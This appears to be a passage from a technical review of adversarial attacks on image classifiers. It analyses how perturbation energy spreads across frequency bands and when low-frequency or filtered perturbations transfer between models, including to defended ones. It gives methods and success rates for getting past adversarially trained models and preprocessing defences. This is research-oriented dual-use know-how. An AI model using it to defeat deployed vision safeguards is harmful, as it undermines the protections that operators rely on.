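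They also tested locally connected networks, which use small filters but learn a separate one for each position in the image. These had less high-frequency energy, so small filters appear to have this effect mainly when the network reuses them across the image. The journal version, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), varied the filter width from 3 to 32 pixels. The high-frequency share of the learned weights' energy fell as the filters grew, and the effect was stronger in deeper networks.

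In theory, the spectra of a linear model's weights and adversarial perturbations should match, but their rank correlation was only 0.24 to 0.35. Ortega Caro and colleagues suggest that an attack needs only some of the directions a model has learned.

### Planting a signal in one band

A more direct test gives networks something useful to learn at a chosen frequency. Ortega Caro and colleagues drew a random pattern for each CIFAR-10 class, confined it to a ring of low, middle or high frequencies, and added it to every training and test image of that class. A network that notices the pattern can classify almost perfectly. The table gives the accuracy of linear networks with $L = 3$, with the baselines that Caro and colleagues added:

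| Type of layer | No pattern | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width convolution | 40.1% | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Locally connected | 42.2% | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Small-filter convolution | 42.5% | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |

Every network learned the low-frequency pattern, but only small-filter convolutional networks reliably learned the other two. Depth also mattered, as the small-filter network with $L = 1$ reached only 50% and 54% on those two patterns. A single linear map could detect any of the patterns, so the differences probably reflect what networks tend to learn in training more than what they can represent. The researchers made the high-frequency pattern a thousand times weaker than the low-frequency one to match the natural falloff in photographs, so comparisons between networks are more reliable than comparisons between frequency bands.

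Another version spread the pattern over a randomly chosen tenth of all frequencies and included nonlinear networks. Accuracy rose from 57% to 98% with small filters and from 52% to 87% with full-width ones, but only from 49% to 55% with fully connected layers. This supports the idea that convolutional networks, including nonlinear ones, readily learn signals that occupy only a few frequencies.

The pattern extends to larger models. Caro and colleagues compared pretrained ImageNet models and found that perturbations for purely convolutional models had more of their energy at high frequencies than perturbations for vision transformers. Transformers were still vulnerable, and in the 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, PGD fooled them on at least 99.7% of images.

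Architectural features other than filter size also affect these sensitivities. *Neural Anisotropy Directions* (2020) trained convolutional networks on artificial datasets in which a single Fourier wave separated the classes, and compared how well each architecture performed on different waves. It identifies pooling layers, which shrink the image inside the network, as a major reason an architecture performs better on some waves than on others.

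### Weight decay and the training images' spectrum

Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, also analysed linear convolutional networks, but their theory favours low frequencies in photographs. The difference comes from weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. For a single layer, and assuming that different frequencies are uncorrelated, the weight at each frequency is

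$$\hat v = \frac{\tau}{\lambda + \tau}\,\hat v_{\text{LS}},$$

where $\tau$ is the training images' power at that frequency, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $\hat v_{\text{LS}}$ is the weight without it. The penalty barely affects frequencies with a lot of power and nearly eliminates those with little.

Weight decay can reverse the result of the two-band example. If we fit that classifier by least squares with the same penalty, its weights are proportional to $\mu_k/(\sigma_k^2+\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0.4$ the two bands have equal weight, and at $\lambda = 1$ the low band holds 81% of the worst perturbation's energy. The same data can therefore produce a classifier that is fragile mostly at high frequencies or mostly at low ones, depending on the strength of the weight decay.

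Stopping training early can have a similar effect, because gradient descent learns strong signals faster than faint ones. In the two-band example, it would fit the low band roughly a hundred times faster. Real networks also seem to learn coarse patterns first. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Wang, Wu and colleagues found that after one pass through CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 classified about 40% of training images correctly using only frequencies up to 4 cycles. They suggest a different reason, that coarse patterns predict the labels more generally. Ortega Caro and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 at successive stages of training and found that the perturbations began large and low-frequency, then became smaller and higher in frequency.

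Godfrey and colleagues predicted that a network's sensitivity would follow the power spectrum of its training images, and more closely with greater depth or weight decay. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet categories, and then on copies of the images with the lowest frequencies removed (up to 8 cycles along each axis). They averaged the gradient within each ring of frequencies instead of summing it.

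VGG networks trained on normal CIFAR-10 images were generally less sensitive at higher frequencies. Those trained on images with the lowest frequencies filtered out had a U-shaped sensitivity curve, with the minimum near the filter's cut-off. Changing the training images therefore changed the sensitivity, but the networks were still sensitive to the lowest frequencies, which they had not seen in training. Godfrey and colleagues suspect that this remaining sensitivity comes from nonlinearities, small convolutional filters and pooling, which their theory omits. It was probably not left over from the random starting weights, because training increased it in many of the networks.

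Networks can be fragile without any training. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that convolutional networks with random weights typically have adversarial perturbations of length around $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. For a 224-pixel colour image, that is about 0.3% of the image's length, up to a constant factor. But most of the untrained networks that Godfrey and colleagues measured were about equally sensitive at all frequencies, so those networks developed their preference for particular frequencies during training.

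The predictions about depth and weight decay held for simpler convolutional networks but failed for ResNets, which appear in many of the experiments above. Depth had no clear effect on a ResNet's sensitivity, and more weight decay seemed to shift that sensitivity towards high frequencies. The training objective can also outweigh the effect of the images' frequency content. Networks trained to spread their outputs evenly over a sphere became more sensitive at higher frequencies, although their synthetic training images had most of their power at low ones. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that spreading the outputs evenly requires the network to amplify faint frequencies, much as the two-band classifier does without a penalty.

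### Reversing the spectrum

Reversing the frequencies in the training images is a strong test of whether the images or the architecture decides where a model is fragile. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, did this after measuring how far ordinary images lie from the decision boundary in each band. They define this distance, the margin, as the length of the shortest perturbation within a set of frequencies $S$ that changes the model's answer:

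$$\min_{\delta \in S} \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad F(x+\delta) \ne F(x).$$

The bands are equal-sized blocks of DCT coefficients, ordered from the lowest frequencies to the highest. The researchers estimated the margin in each band with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. A small margin means the model is fragile in that band.

The margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and a small network trained on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 they were fairly uniform. Other convolutional architectures showed similar trends on the same datasets.

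The researchers then flipped each image's grid of DCT coefficients horizontally and vertically, which swapped low frequencies with high ones, and trained new networks on the resulting images. On ImageNet and MNIST, the small margins moved from low to high frequencies, which shows that the architecture alone did not determine them. On CIFAR-10, the flip had little visible effect because the margins were nearly uniform to begin with.

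The new margins were not an exact mirror image, so the architecture may still have had some influence. The flip left accuracy on MNIST at 99.3% but reduced ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76% to 68%. The drop could mean that flipped images are harder for the network to learn, but the researchers also cut the ImageNet training run short and did not tune its settings.

In a second experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 images that kept only the lowest quarter of the DCT coefficients. Its margins at high frequencies became large, and it still classified 90% of normal test images correctly, compared with 93% after ordinary training. Briefly fine-tuning an ordinarily trained network on the filtered images had the same effect. Networks evidently stay sensitive to fine detail only while it helps them classify the training images.

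### When useful information goes unused

A network may not use the information available at a given frequency. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the lowest-frequency quarter of the coefficients from MNIST, and a ResNet-18 trained on what remained classified 98.7% of similarly filtered test images correctly. The higher frequencies are therefore enough to identify the digits almost perfectly, yet networks trained on unfiltered MNIST are insensitive to them.

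Ortega Caro and colleagues found that the spectra of MNIST perturbations did not differ between architectures, and attributed this to a lack of useful high-frequency information. But the filtered digits suggest that the information exists and that coarse patterns are strong enough that networks don't use it. Either weight decay or the faster learning of strong signals could cause this.

### Features that are predictive but fragile

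The two-band classifier relies on the high band because it predicts the label, even though a small perturbation can reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial vulnerability in general arises from such features. They treat a feature as a function $f$ of the image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation:

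$$\mathbb{E}\left[y f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} y f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

In the toy example, both bands have a correlation of 0.71 with the label. A perturbation of length 0.4 lowers that correlation to 0.57 when applied to the low band, but reverses it to −0.71 when applied to the high band, so the high band points to the wrong class.

To test whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary model assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it as that class. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog but be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these images classified 63.3% of normal test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% by guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to identify real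 cats. A small part of the accuracy may come from traces of robust features that the perturbations also introduced.

A stricter version always relabelled a given class as the same wrong class, so the visible content consistently predicted the wrong label. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy on normal images. This result is harder to attribute to traces of robust features, because learning from them would have lowered that accuracy.

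These experiments also suggest why perturbations transfer. If two models learn the same fragile features from similar data, a perturbation that changes those features should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images perturbed against a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's perturbations most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images. In this theory, the fragile features need not be high-frequency. Some perturbations may exploit no useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. If so, there is little reason to expect them to transfer.

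Wang and colleagues argued that many of the fragile features on CIFAR-10 are high-frequency. They found test images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly using only the frequencies above 12 cycles, which people can barely see, but misclassified using only the lower frequencies. These were selected examples, and networks learned poorly from high frequencies alone. Networks trained only on frequencies up to 4 cycles classified 62% of normal test images correctly, compared with 20% for those trained only on frequencies above 4 cycles. Networks trained only on frequencies above 8 cycles did no better than guessing.

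That comparison probably understates how informative fine detail is, because the test images contained strong low frequencies that the second group of networks had not been trained on. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues avoided this mismatch by training a DenseNet-121 on a mixture of low-pass and high-pass CIFAR-10 images. The network classified 57% of test images correctly using only the highest-frequency quarter of the coefficients.

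Wang and colleagues smoothed the first-layer filters of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, mixing each weight with its neighbours to suppress high-frequency features. Accuracy under a PGD attack with a budget of about 8/255 rose from 0.3% to only 8.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. They did not retrain the network, which may explain much of the lost accuracy on clean images. But the network clearly remained fragile in other ways, which suggests that high-frequency features were not the main source of its fragility.

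### Weighing the two accounts

The reversed-spectrum experiment is the best evidence on what determines the broad pattern of sensitivity, because it changes the images and keeps the architecture fixed. For ImageNet and MNIST, it favours the data over the architecture as the explanation. A general bias of small filters towards high frequencies cannot explain why ordinary ImageNet networks, which use small filters, have their smallest margins at low frequencies.

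The architectural experiments instead compare different networks on the same images, and they show a real effect within a dataset, most clearly with the planted signals. Results from Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show that architecture also matters among ordinary convolutional networks. When they removed the upper frequencies from CIFAR-10 test images, accuracy fell from between 89% and 93% on the full images to 61% for VGG-19, 47% for ResNet-18 and 27% for DenseNet-121.

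Architecture probably has the most influence when several frequency bands each carry enough information to classify the images, as on CIFAR-10. Caro and colleagues take a similar view in the journal version, where the bias towards high frequencies matters mainly for datasets in which those frequencies are useful. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained only convolutional networks on reversed images, so their results can't show how much a different architecture would have changed the margins. A fuller test would also train non-convolutional networks on those images.

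## When removing high frequencies improves transfer

Transfer depends on which frequencies both the source and target models are sensitive to. Removing the high frequencies from a perturbation lets the attacker strengthen the low ones within the same budget, but loses any effect the high ones would have had on the target. A short calculation shows when this improves transfer.

### The overlap condition

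Let $g_A$ be the source model's input gradient for an image and $g_B$ the target's. A small perturbation $\delta$ raises the target's loss by roughly $\langle \delta, g_B \rangle$, which multiplies each pixel's change by the target's gradient at that pixel and adds up the products. The attacker can't see $g_B$, so under an ℓ2 budget they take a step of length $\varepsilon$ along $g_A$ instead. As *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) shows, the target's loss then rises by

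$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{\langle g_A, g_B\rangle}{\lVert g_A\rVert} = \varepsilon\,\lVert g_B\rVert\,\cos(g_A, g_B).$$

Transfer should therefore be stronger when the target's gradient is large and when it points in a similar direction to the source's. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested the effect of gradient size, using some local models as sources and others as targets, and found that perturbations tended to transfer better when the target's gradient was larger, regardless of the attack or source model.

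Now suppose the attacker keeps only the part of the source gradient in a set of frequency bands $S$, written $g_{A,S}$, and rescales it to length $\varepsilon$. The target's loss rises by

$$\Delta L_S \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{\langle g_{A,S}, g_B\rangle}{\lVert g_{A,S}\rVert}.$$

If the two gradients overlap positively to begin with, filtering helps when

$$\frac{\langle g_{A,S}, g_B\rangle}{\langle g_A, g_B\rangle} > \frac{\lVert g_{A,S}\rVert}{\lVert g_A\rVert}.$$

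The left side is the share of the overlap that survives the filter, and the right side is the share of the source gradient's length that survives. So filtering helps when it removes a larger share of the source gradient's length than of its overlap with the target.

Because the DCT is orthonormal, the overlap is the sum over bands $\sum_k a_k b_k c_k$, where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the lengths of the source's and target's gradients in band $k$, and $c_k$ is the cosine of the angle between them in that band.

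Here is an example with invented numbers. The source's gradient has length 1 in the low band and 2 in the high band, and its cosine with the target's gradient is 0.6 in the low band and 0.4 in the high band. The table gives the rise in the target's loss, divided by $\varepsilon$.

| Target's gradient (low, high) | Full perturbation | Low band only | High band only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended (1, 2) | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
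| Adversarially trained (1, 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

For the undefended target, the full perturbation scores $(1 \times 1 \times 0.6 + 2 \times 2 \times 0.4)/\sqrt{5} = 0.98$. Filtering lowers this score because the low band contains 45% of the source gradient's length but only 27% of the overlap. The adversarially trained target barely responds to high frequencies, so the low band contains 88% of the overlap. Filtering doubles the effect on this target because it removes the high frequencies that took up most of the perturbation budget.

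Filtering can also help when the two models' gradients align poorly in the high band, even if both models are sensitive to it. This is the usual explanation for why low frequencies should transfer. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) cites earlier analysis that found the source-specific part of the gradient mostly at high frequencies. But better alignment at low frequencies is not enough. In the example, the gradients align better in the low band, yet filtering still removes 39% of the effect on the undefended target. The high-band cosine would have to fall from 0.4 to below about 0.19 for filtering to help.

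An attacker can also reduce a band's weight instead of removing the band entirely, which allows finer control. If the attacker knew the target's strengths and the cosines, the best weight for each band would be proportional to $b_k c_k$. Against the undefended target, these weights are 0.6 and 0.8, which reduce the high band slightly and raise the score from 0.98 to 1.00. Against the adversarially trained target, the best weights nearly eliminate the high band. *Season* (2026) criticises some earlier transfer methods for suppressing much of the high-frequency content, and instead separates that content from the rest and uses it to attack background textures. There is still no agreed rule, and *Frame the adversary* (2026) says it is unclear whether and how attacks should rely on particular frequencies.

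The calculation assumes that both gradients stay constant along the perturbation, which is a poor assumption for an attack with many steps. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) measured the cosine between source and target gradients for tens of model pairs and found that, after some initial steps, the gradients could become increasingly different as the attack continued. The calculation also uses an ℓ2 budget, whereas most of the experiments below use ℓ∞, where taking the sign of the gradient changes the balance between frequency bands. The overlap condition is therefore more useful for predicting whether filtering helps than for predicting how much it helps.

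### Low frequencies against other masks

Sharma and colleagues ran the most careful test of whether low frequencies improve transfer. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, 299 pixels wide, from the toolkit for a 2017 competition on attacks and defences. They attacked with the momentum iterative method, using a budget of 16/255 and one or ten steps for untargeted attacks, and a budget of 32/255 and ten steps for targeted attacks.

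They compared unrestricted perturbations with perturbations confined by their four equal-sized masks (low, middle, high and random), and averaged the random-mask results over three seeds.

When the masks keep 128 × 128 coefficients, or 18.3% of the total, the low mask stops at 64 cycles per image along each axis. Judging from its construction, the middle mask keeps only waves with at least about 95 cycles along one axis, and the high mask starts at about 135. The test therefore compares coarse and moderately fine patterns with very fine ones, not the lowest frequencies with what other papers call the middle band.

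The undefended target was NASNet-Large, a convolutional network. There were five defended targets. One was an Inception-ResNet that had gone through ensemble adversarial training, which uses perturbations computed on several models. The other four put a preprocessor from one of the competition's top four defences in front of that same network:

- a neural network trained to remove perturbations (the winning entry)
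- random resizing and padding
- a set of shifts, rotations, zooms and shears
- median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood

The transfer tests used perturbations from four sources: an undefended Inception-v3, a group of three undefended networks, an adversarially trained Inception-v3, and a group of three adversarially trained networks. Pairing each source with the five defended targets gave 20 combinations.

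Low-frequency perturbations beat those from the other three masks throughout, so a smaller search space can't explain the advantage. Gaussian smoothing of the perturbation, and shrinking it and enlarging it again, gave the same trends as the low mask. The comparison with unrestricted perturbations was more mixed:

| Setting | Target | Low-frequency compared with unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Undefended | Worse |
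| White-box | Adversarially trained | Better with one step and in targeted attacks, but not in untargeted attacks with ten steps |
| Grey-box | Adversarially trained, with a preprocessor | Much better |
| Transfer | Defended | Much better untargeted, but no success in targeted attacks |
| Transfer | Undefended, from undefended sources | No better |

The transfer results follow the pattern in the two-band example. With low-frequency perturbations, the defended models were roughly as vulnerable as the undefended one, and the difference almost disappeared when the source was adversarially trained. In the example, the low-band score is the same for both targets, and the adversarially trained target has an advantage only when the perturbation also contains high frequencies. Sharma and colleagues similarly concluded that the defences had removed vulnerability mainly at higher frequencies. They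 argue that undefended models share vulnerabilities outside the low band, so restricting a perturbation to that band discards components that would help against those models.

Low-frequency perturbations also worked against the preprocessors. They succeeded as often against the competition's winning defence as against the same network without the preprocessor, even in targeted attacks. A defence that removes fine detail from an image makes the combined system insensitive to high frequencies, which affects the overlap in the same way as a weak high-frequency gradient.

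Greater ℓ2 length can't explain the low-frequency gains, at least in the one-step tests. In those tests, an unrestricted perturbation changes almost every pixel by the full budget, so its ℓ2 length is already close to the maximum the budget allows. Masking out its high frequencies can only shorten it, although this may push individual pixels past the ℓ∞ limit.

The overlap condition does not explain the white-box gains. When the source and target are the same model, the full gradient is already the best direction to a first approximation, so removing part of it can only reduce the effect. Yet the low-frequency attack beat the unrestricted one on the adversarially trained network after a single step of 16/255. That step is large, so the gradient at the original image may poorly predict the loss at the end of the step. The low-frequency part of the gradient may stay accurate farther from the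 original image. Sharma and colleagues describe the benefit as needing fewer steps. After ten steps, the unrestricted attack succeeded consistently, and the mask only limited the attack.

The five defended targets all contain the same adversarially trained network, so they are not five independent tests. The finding that low frequencies don't help between undefended models comes from one target and two choices of source, all convolutional. These experiments are still the best direct comparison because only the frequencies change between conditions.

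### Targeted transfer

Neither the unrestricted nor the low-frequency attack could make the defended models give a chosen wrong label, even with the doubled budget. This is probably because the perturbation has to move the target model towards the chosen label as well as raise the loss for the correct one, which requires closer agreement between the source and target models.

In *LFAA*, Wang, Shi and Wang (2023) report improvements of 3.2% to 15.5% in targeted transfer over earlier methods. Their method removes the original image's fine detail by blurring it and adds a pattern from a trained generator, which contains fine texture typical of the target class. It is therefore not a low-pass attack, although its name stands for "Low-Frequency Adversarial Attack". In a preliminary test, replacing the high frequencies of 1,000 images with those of a bull mastiff photograph made five networks misclassify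 21% to 42% of them, though they labeled at most 6% as bull mastiffs. This work is evidence that high frequencies can carry information about a target class across models, and it doesn't conflict with Sharma and colleagues' findings.

### CIFAR-10, where filtering only hurt

Sharma and colleagues repeated the low-frequency test on CIFAR-10, attacking the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps. They generated the transfer attacks on two separate networks of the same architecture, one adversarially trained and one undefended. The table gives untargeted success rates on 1,000 images.

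| Coefficients kept per side | Share of all coefficients | White-box | Transfer from adversarially trained source | Transfer from undefended source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (no filter) | 100% | 54.6% | 38.1% | 14.4% |
| 24 | 56% | 48.1% | 33.1% | 14.4% |
| 16 | 25% | 46.4% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| 8 | 6% | 37.0% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 26.5% | 20.0% | 14.0% |

The perturbation becomes less effective as the filter gets stricter. The overlap condition predicts this for the white-box column. The result is also unsurprising when the source and target are both adversarially trained, because their gradients are probably strong in the same bands. If both models in the two-band example had a strength of 1 in the low band and 0.1 in the high band, removing the high band would make almost no difference, and a mask that also removed some of the useful frequencies would weaken the perturbation.

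Filtering made no difference for the undefended source, which is harder to explain. Maiya and colleagues found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, unlike ordinary ones, are more vulnerable to low-frequency attacks than to high-frequency ones, so it seems filtering should have helped. The target misclassifies 12.9% of normal test images, so a success rate of 14.4% probably means that these perturbations had almost no effect with or without the filter. The two models' gradients may have little in common even at low frequencies. Filtering may also have raised the target's loss, but not enough to change its predictions.

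Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to image size, since a 32-pixel image has too narrow a range of frequencies for filtering to help. An unfiltered CIFAR-10 perturbation contains frequencies only up to 16 cycles per image, the same limit as their strictest ImageNet mask. But the defences also differed, because the CIFAR-10 model was trained on PGD perturbations computed against itself, while the ImageNet network used ensemble adversarial training. The low-frequency weakness they found on ImageNet may therefore partly reflect ensemble adversarial training.

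Some of the CIFAR-10 model's remaining weakness is at very low frequencies. The white-box attack restricted to 1.6% of the coefficients still caused about a third as many extra errors as the unrestricted attack.

### Filtering the training images

Bernhard and colleagues trained specialised models on filtered images, rather than filtering the perturbation, and measured transfer between these models and one trained on normal images. They placed each specialised model's training filter in front of it so that it could process unfiltered images. They tested on CIFAR-10, SVHN and Small ImageNet, their own set of 224-pixel ImageNet photographs grouped into ten broad categories. They used an attack designed for transfer, with 40 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, or about 8/255.

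On all three datasets, stronger low-pass filtering reduced transfer in both directions. Perturbations from the low-pass model were concentrated at low frequencies and became less effective against the regular model. This agrees with the finding that low frequencies don't help transfer between undefended models, and adds evidence from two datasets and some different architectures.

When the low-pass model was the target, its filter removed the high-frequency part of the regular model's perturbation. In the two-band example, such a target has a gradient of 1 in the low band and 0 in the high band, so the regular model's full perturbation would score only 0.27, while a perturbation confined to the low band would score 0.60. The attacker would therefore do better by filtering the perturbation too, but Bernhard and colleagues did not include that attack in their transfer test.

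Perturbations from the regular model reduced the accuracy of high-pass models to about 10% on CIFAR-10, 20% on SVHN and 50% on Small ImageNet, almost regardless of how strict the filter was. Perturbations from high-pass models transferred steadily less to the regular model as the filter became stricter. One possible reason for the difference is that a model trained only on faint detail has to amplify it, so even a small part of a broad perturbation can fool the model. A perturbation confined to very high frequencies overlaps with only a small part of the regular model's gradient.

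Bernhard and colleagues concluded that an effective perturbation has to use a wide part of the spectrum. Their test isolates the effect of frequency less cleanly than masking the perturbation does, because a model trained on heavily filtered images learns different features and may agree less with a regular model even in the frequencies they share.

### Source models with a little robustness

An attacker can also choose a different source model. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) computed targeted perturbations on ResNet-50 networks adversarially trained with different ℓ2 budgets. The networks trained with tiny budgets were the most useful sources. For a 224×224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 allows a root-mean-square change of about 0.07 brightness levels on the 0–255 scale.

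The test used 1,000 ImageNet images, 300 attack steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The table shows the share of images that each target model labeled as the attacker's chosen class.

| Source's training budget | Average of eight convolutional targets | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 43.2% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 72.6% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 57.4% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

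For convolutional targets, success peaked when the source's training budget was about 0.1 and fell at larger budgets. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust source doesn't use many of the fragile features that ordinary targets use, so its perturbations don't change those features. Perturbations from an ordinary source didn't transfer to targets that were adversarially trained with a budget of 3, but success increased substantially as the source became more robust.

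The overlap condition explains the result for robust targets. In the two-band example, replacing the undefended source with an adversarially trained one raises the score against an adversarially trained target from 0.30 to 0.60. But it lowers the score against an undefended target from 0.98 to 0.68, whereas in the experiment, slightly robust sources transferred better to undefended targets than undefended sources did. Something other than first-order overlap must account for that improvement.

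A simple low-pass effect is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. The attack smoothed the gradient of every source in the comparison with a Gaussian filter, which reduces high frequencies, yet the slightly robust source still added nearly 30 percentage points on average. Sharma and colleagues also found that low-frequency masks did not make targeted attacks transfer well, although they attacked defended models and used a much shorter attack.

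*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) explains the peak as a trade-off between gradient similarity and smoothness. Gradient similarity is the cosine between the source's and target's gradients, as in the overlap condition. Smoothness is how slowly the source's gradient changes as the image changes. The paper measures smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, where a smaller value means a smoother model. In a smooth model, the direction that raises the loss at the original image keeps raising it further along the perturbation.

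Adversarial training encourages smoothness because it penalises sharp rises in the loss near each training image. If the original image is at a local minimum of the loss, a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can raise the loss by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,\varepsilon^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is that largest eigenvalue. Reducing the loss on perturbed images therefore also reduces $\sigma$. Zhang and colleagues found that smoothness improved rapidly at small training budgets and then levelled off, while similarity to ordinary targets declined gradually. Transfer improves while the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity, and then gets worse.

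They also tested a method that makes the source smoother without perturbing its training images. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. In untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, perturbations from an ordinary source fooled VGG-16 on 71.4% of images. An adversarially trained source raised this to 82.7%, and a SAM source to 94.1%. On ImageNette, the better of the two methods depended on the target and the budget. Much of the benefit of a slightly robust source thus seems to come from smoothness, which describes how the loss curves rather than which spatial frequencies the image contains. The two may be related, because adversarial training also shifts a model's gradient towards lower frequencies, but these experiments did not separate their effects.

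Springer and colleagues offer a complementary explanation based on features. They altered one image until the source's internal representation of it resembled that of a second image, then measured how similar the target's representations of the two images were. With VGG-16 as the target, the average cosine similarity was 0.33 for an ordinary source, 0.53 for a source trained at a budget of 0.1, and 0.38 for one trained at a budget of 3. The other convolutional targets showed a similar rise and fall. Slightly robust networks therefore seem to learn features that many different networks share, while two ordinary networks may share only a few very fragile ones.

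An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021), suggests why removing a frequency band does not have the same effect. They argue that many fragile features respond to small parts of larger, meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose. They trained a CIFAR-10 network so that only fragile features predicted the labels, then tested it on images rebuilt to preserve only the features of a robust classifier. Its accuracy was 21% to 23%, compared with 10% by chance. In a stricter version, where relying on robust features would have reduced accuracy, it was 11% to 14%. The stricter test shows only a small effect, but it suggests that fragile and robust features respond to some of the same patterns. A dog's nose includes both coarse and fine frequencies, so a low-pass filter would not neatly separate the features that models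 share from those they don't.

### Attacks through image generators

Several recent attacks produce low-frequency perturbations by changing an image's latent representation instead of its pixels. A latent representation is a compressed version of an image, made here by part of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and a decoder turns it back into pixels. These attacks often transfer well, but they differ from pixel attacks in more than frequency, so their success is only correlational evidence that low frequencies improve transfer.

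Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, adjusted an image's latent representation to raise the loss of a ResNet-50. The resulting perturbations fooled nine test models, including the ResNet-50, on an average of 89.9% of images, compared with 83.4% for the best competing method. In a sample of 100 images, these perturbations had much more of their energy at low frequencies than the competing ones did. Shaar and colleagues attribute the better transfer to this low-frequency bias. However, the attack also averages its loss over randomly resized and cropped copies of the image, uses a different optimiser and has only a soft limit on pixel changes, all of which may also affect transfer.

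The soft limit allows larger perturbations. A perturbation that never exceeds 16/255 has a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of at least 24.05 decibels, where lower values mean larger changes. The latent attack averaged 22.26 decibels, which corresponds to about 1.5 times the squared error of changing every pixel by the full 16/255. Part of this error comes from encoding and decoding the image, which changes it even without an attack, but the comparison with attacks that stay within the limit is still uneven.

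Shaar and colleagues also tested the components of their attack separately. Adjusting the latent representation alone gave an average success rate of 96.8%. Adding periodic Gaussian smoothing of the latent changes, meant to suppress high-frequency artefacts, reduced this to 82.0%. Smoothing also raised the PSNR from 19.87 to 22.98 decibels, roughly halving the squared error. The perturbation therefore became smaller as well as smoother, and either change could have reduced transfer.

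In *IDATA*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) impose a low-frequency constraint more directly. They use a wavelet transform, which separates patterns by scale and position, to split the latent representation into a coarse part and a detailed part, and they change only the coarse part. They present this constraint as a way to improve transfer, but in their tests, adding it lowered the average success rate from 67.1% to 64.4% in one version of the attack and from 67.3% to 65.0% in another.

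The constraint did improve image quality, reducing a standard measure of visible difference from 0.162 to 0.143 in the first version. A low-frequency attack might therefore transfer better than an unrestricted one if both were equally visible, but this comparison did not hold visibility fixed. The coarse part also contains only a quarter of the latent values, so the constraint shrinks the attacker's search space as well as changing the frequencies.

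## Transfer between convolutional networks and transformers

Convolutional networks and transformers are the two main families of image classifier, and perturbations often transfer poorly between them. Transformers seem to be more sensitive than convolutional networks to coarser patterns, but removing fine detail from a perturbation has not reliably made it more effective against them. The evidence therefore only partly supports the idea that both families are sensitive to the same low and middle frequencies, and that an attacker could improve transfer by concentrating on those.

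### How the two kinds of layer treat frequencies

A convolution can favour either low or high frequencies because its weights can be negative. The weights −1, 2, −1 cancel a flat row of pixels and multiply an alternating pattern by four. The weights 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 keep the flat row and cancel the alternating pattern.

A transformer represents each image patch as a list of numbers, called a token. In a self-attention layer, each patch $i$ receives a weighted average of information from all the patches:

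$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j a_{ij} = 1.$$

Here $v_j$ is a transformed copy of token $j$, and the layer computes new weights $a_{ij}$ for each image. Because the weights can't be negative, the layer tends to smooth out differences between patches. If all the weights were equal, only the average over the whole image would remain. Park and Kim argued in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (2022) that self-attention therefore acts as a low-pass filter and convolution as a high-pass one. Their paper is a common starting point for the view that transformers rely on shape and convolutional networks on texture.

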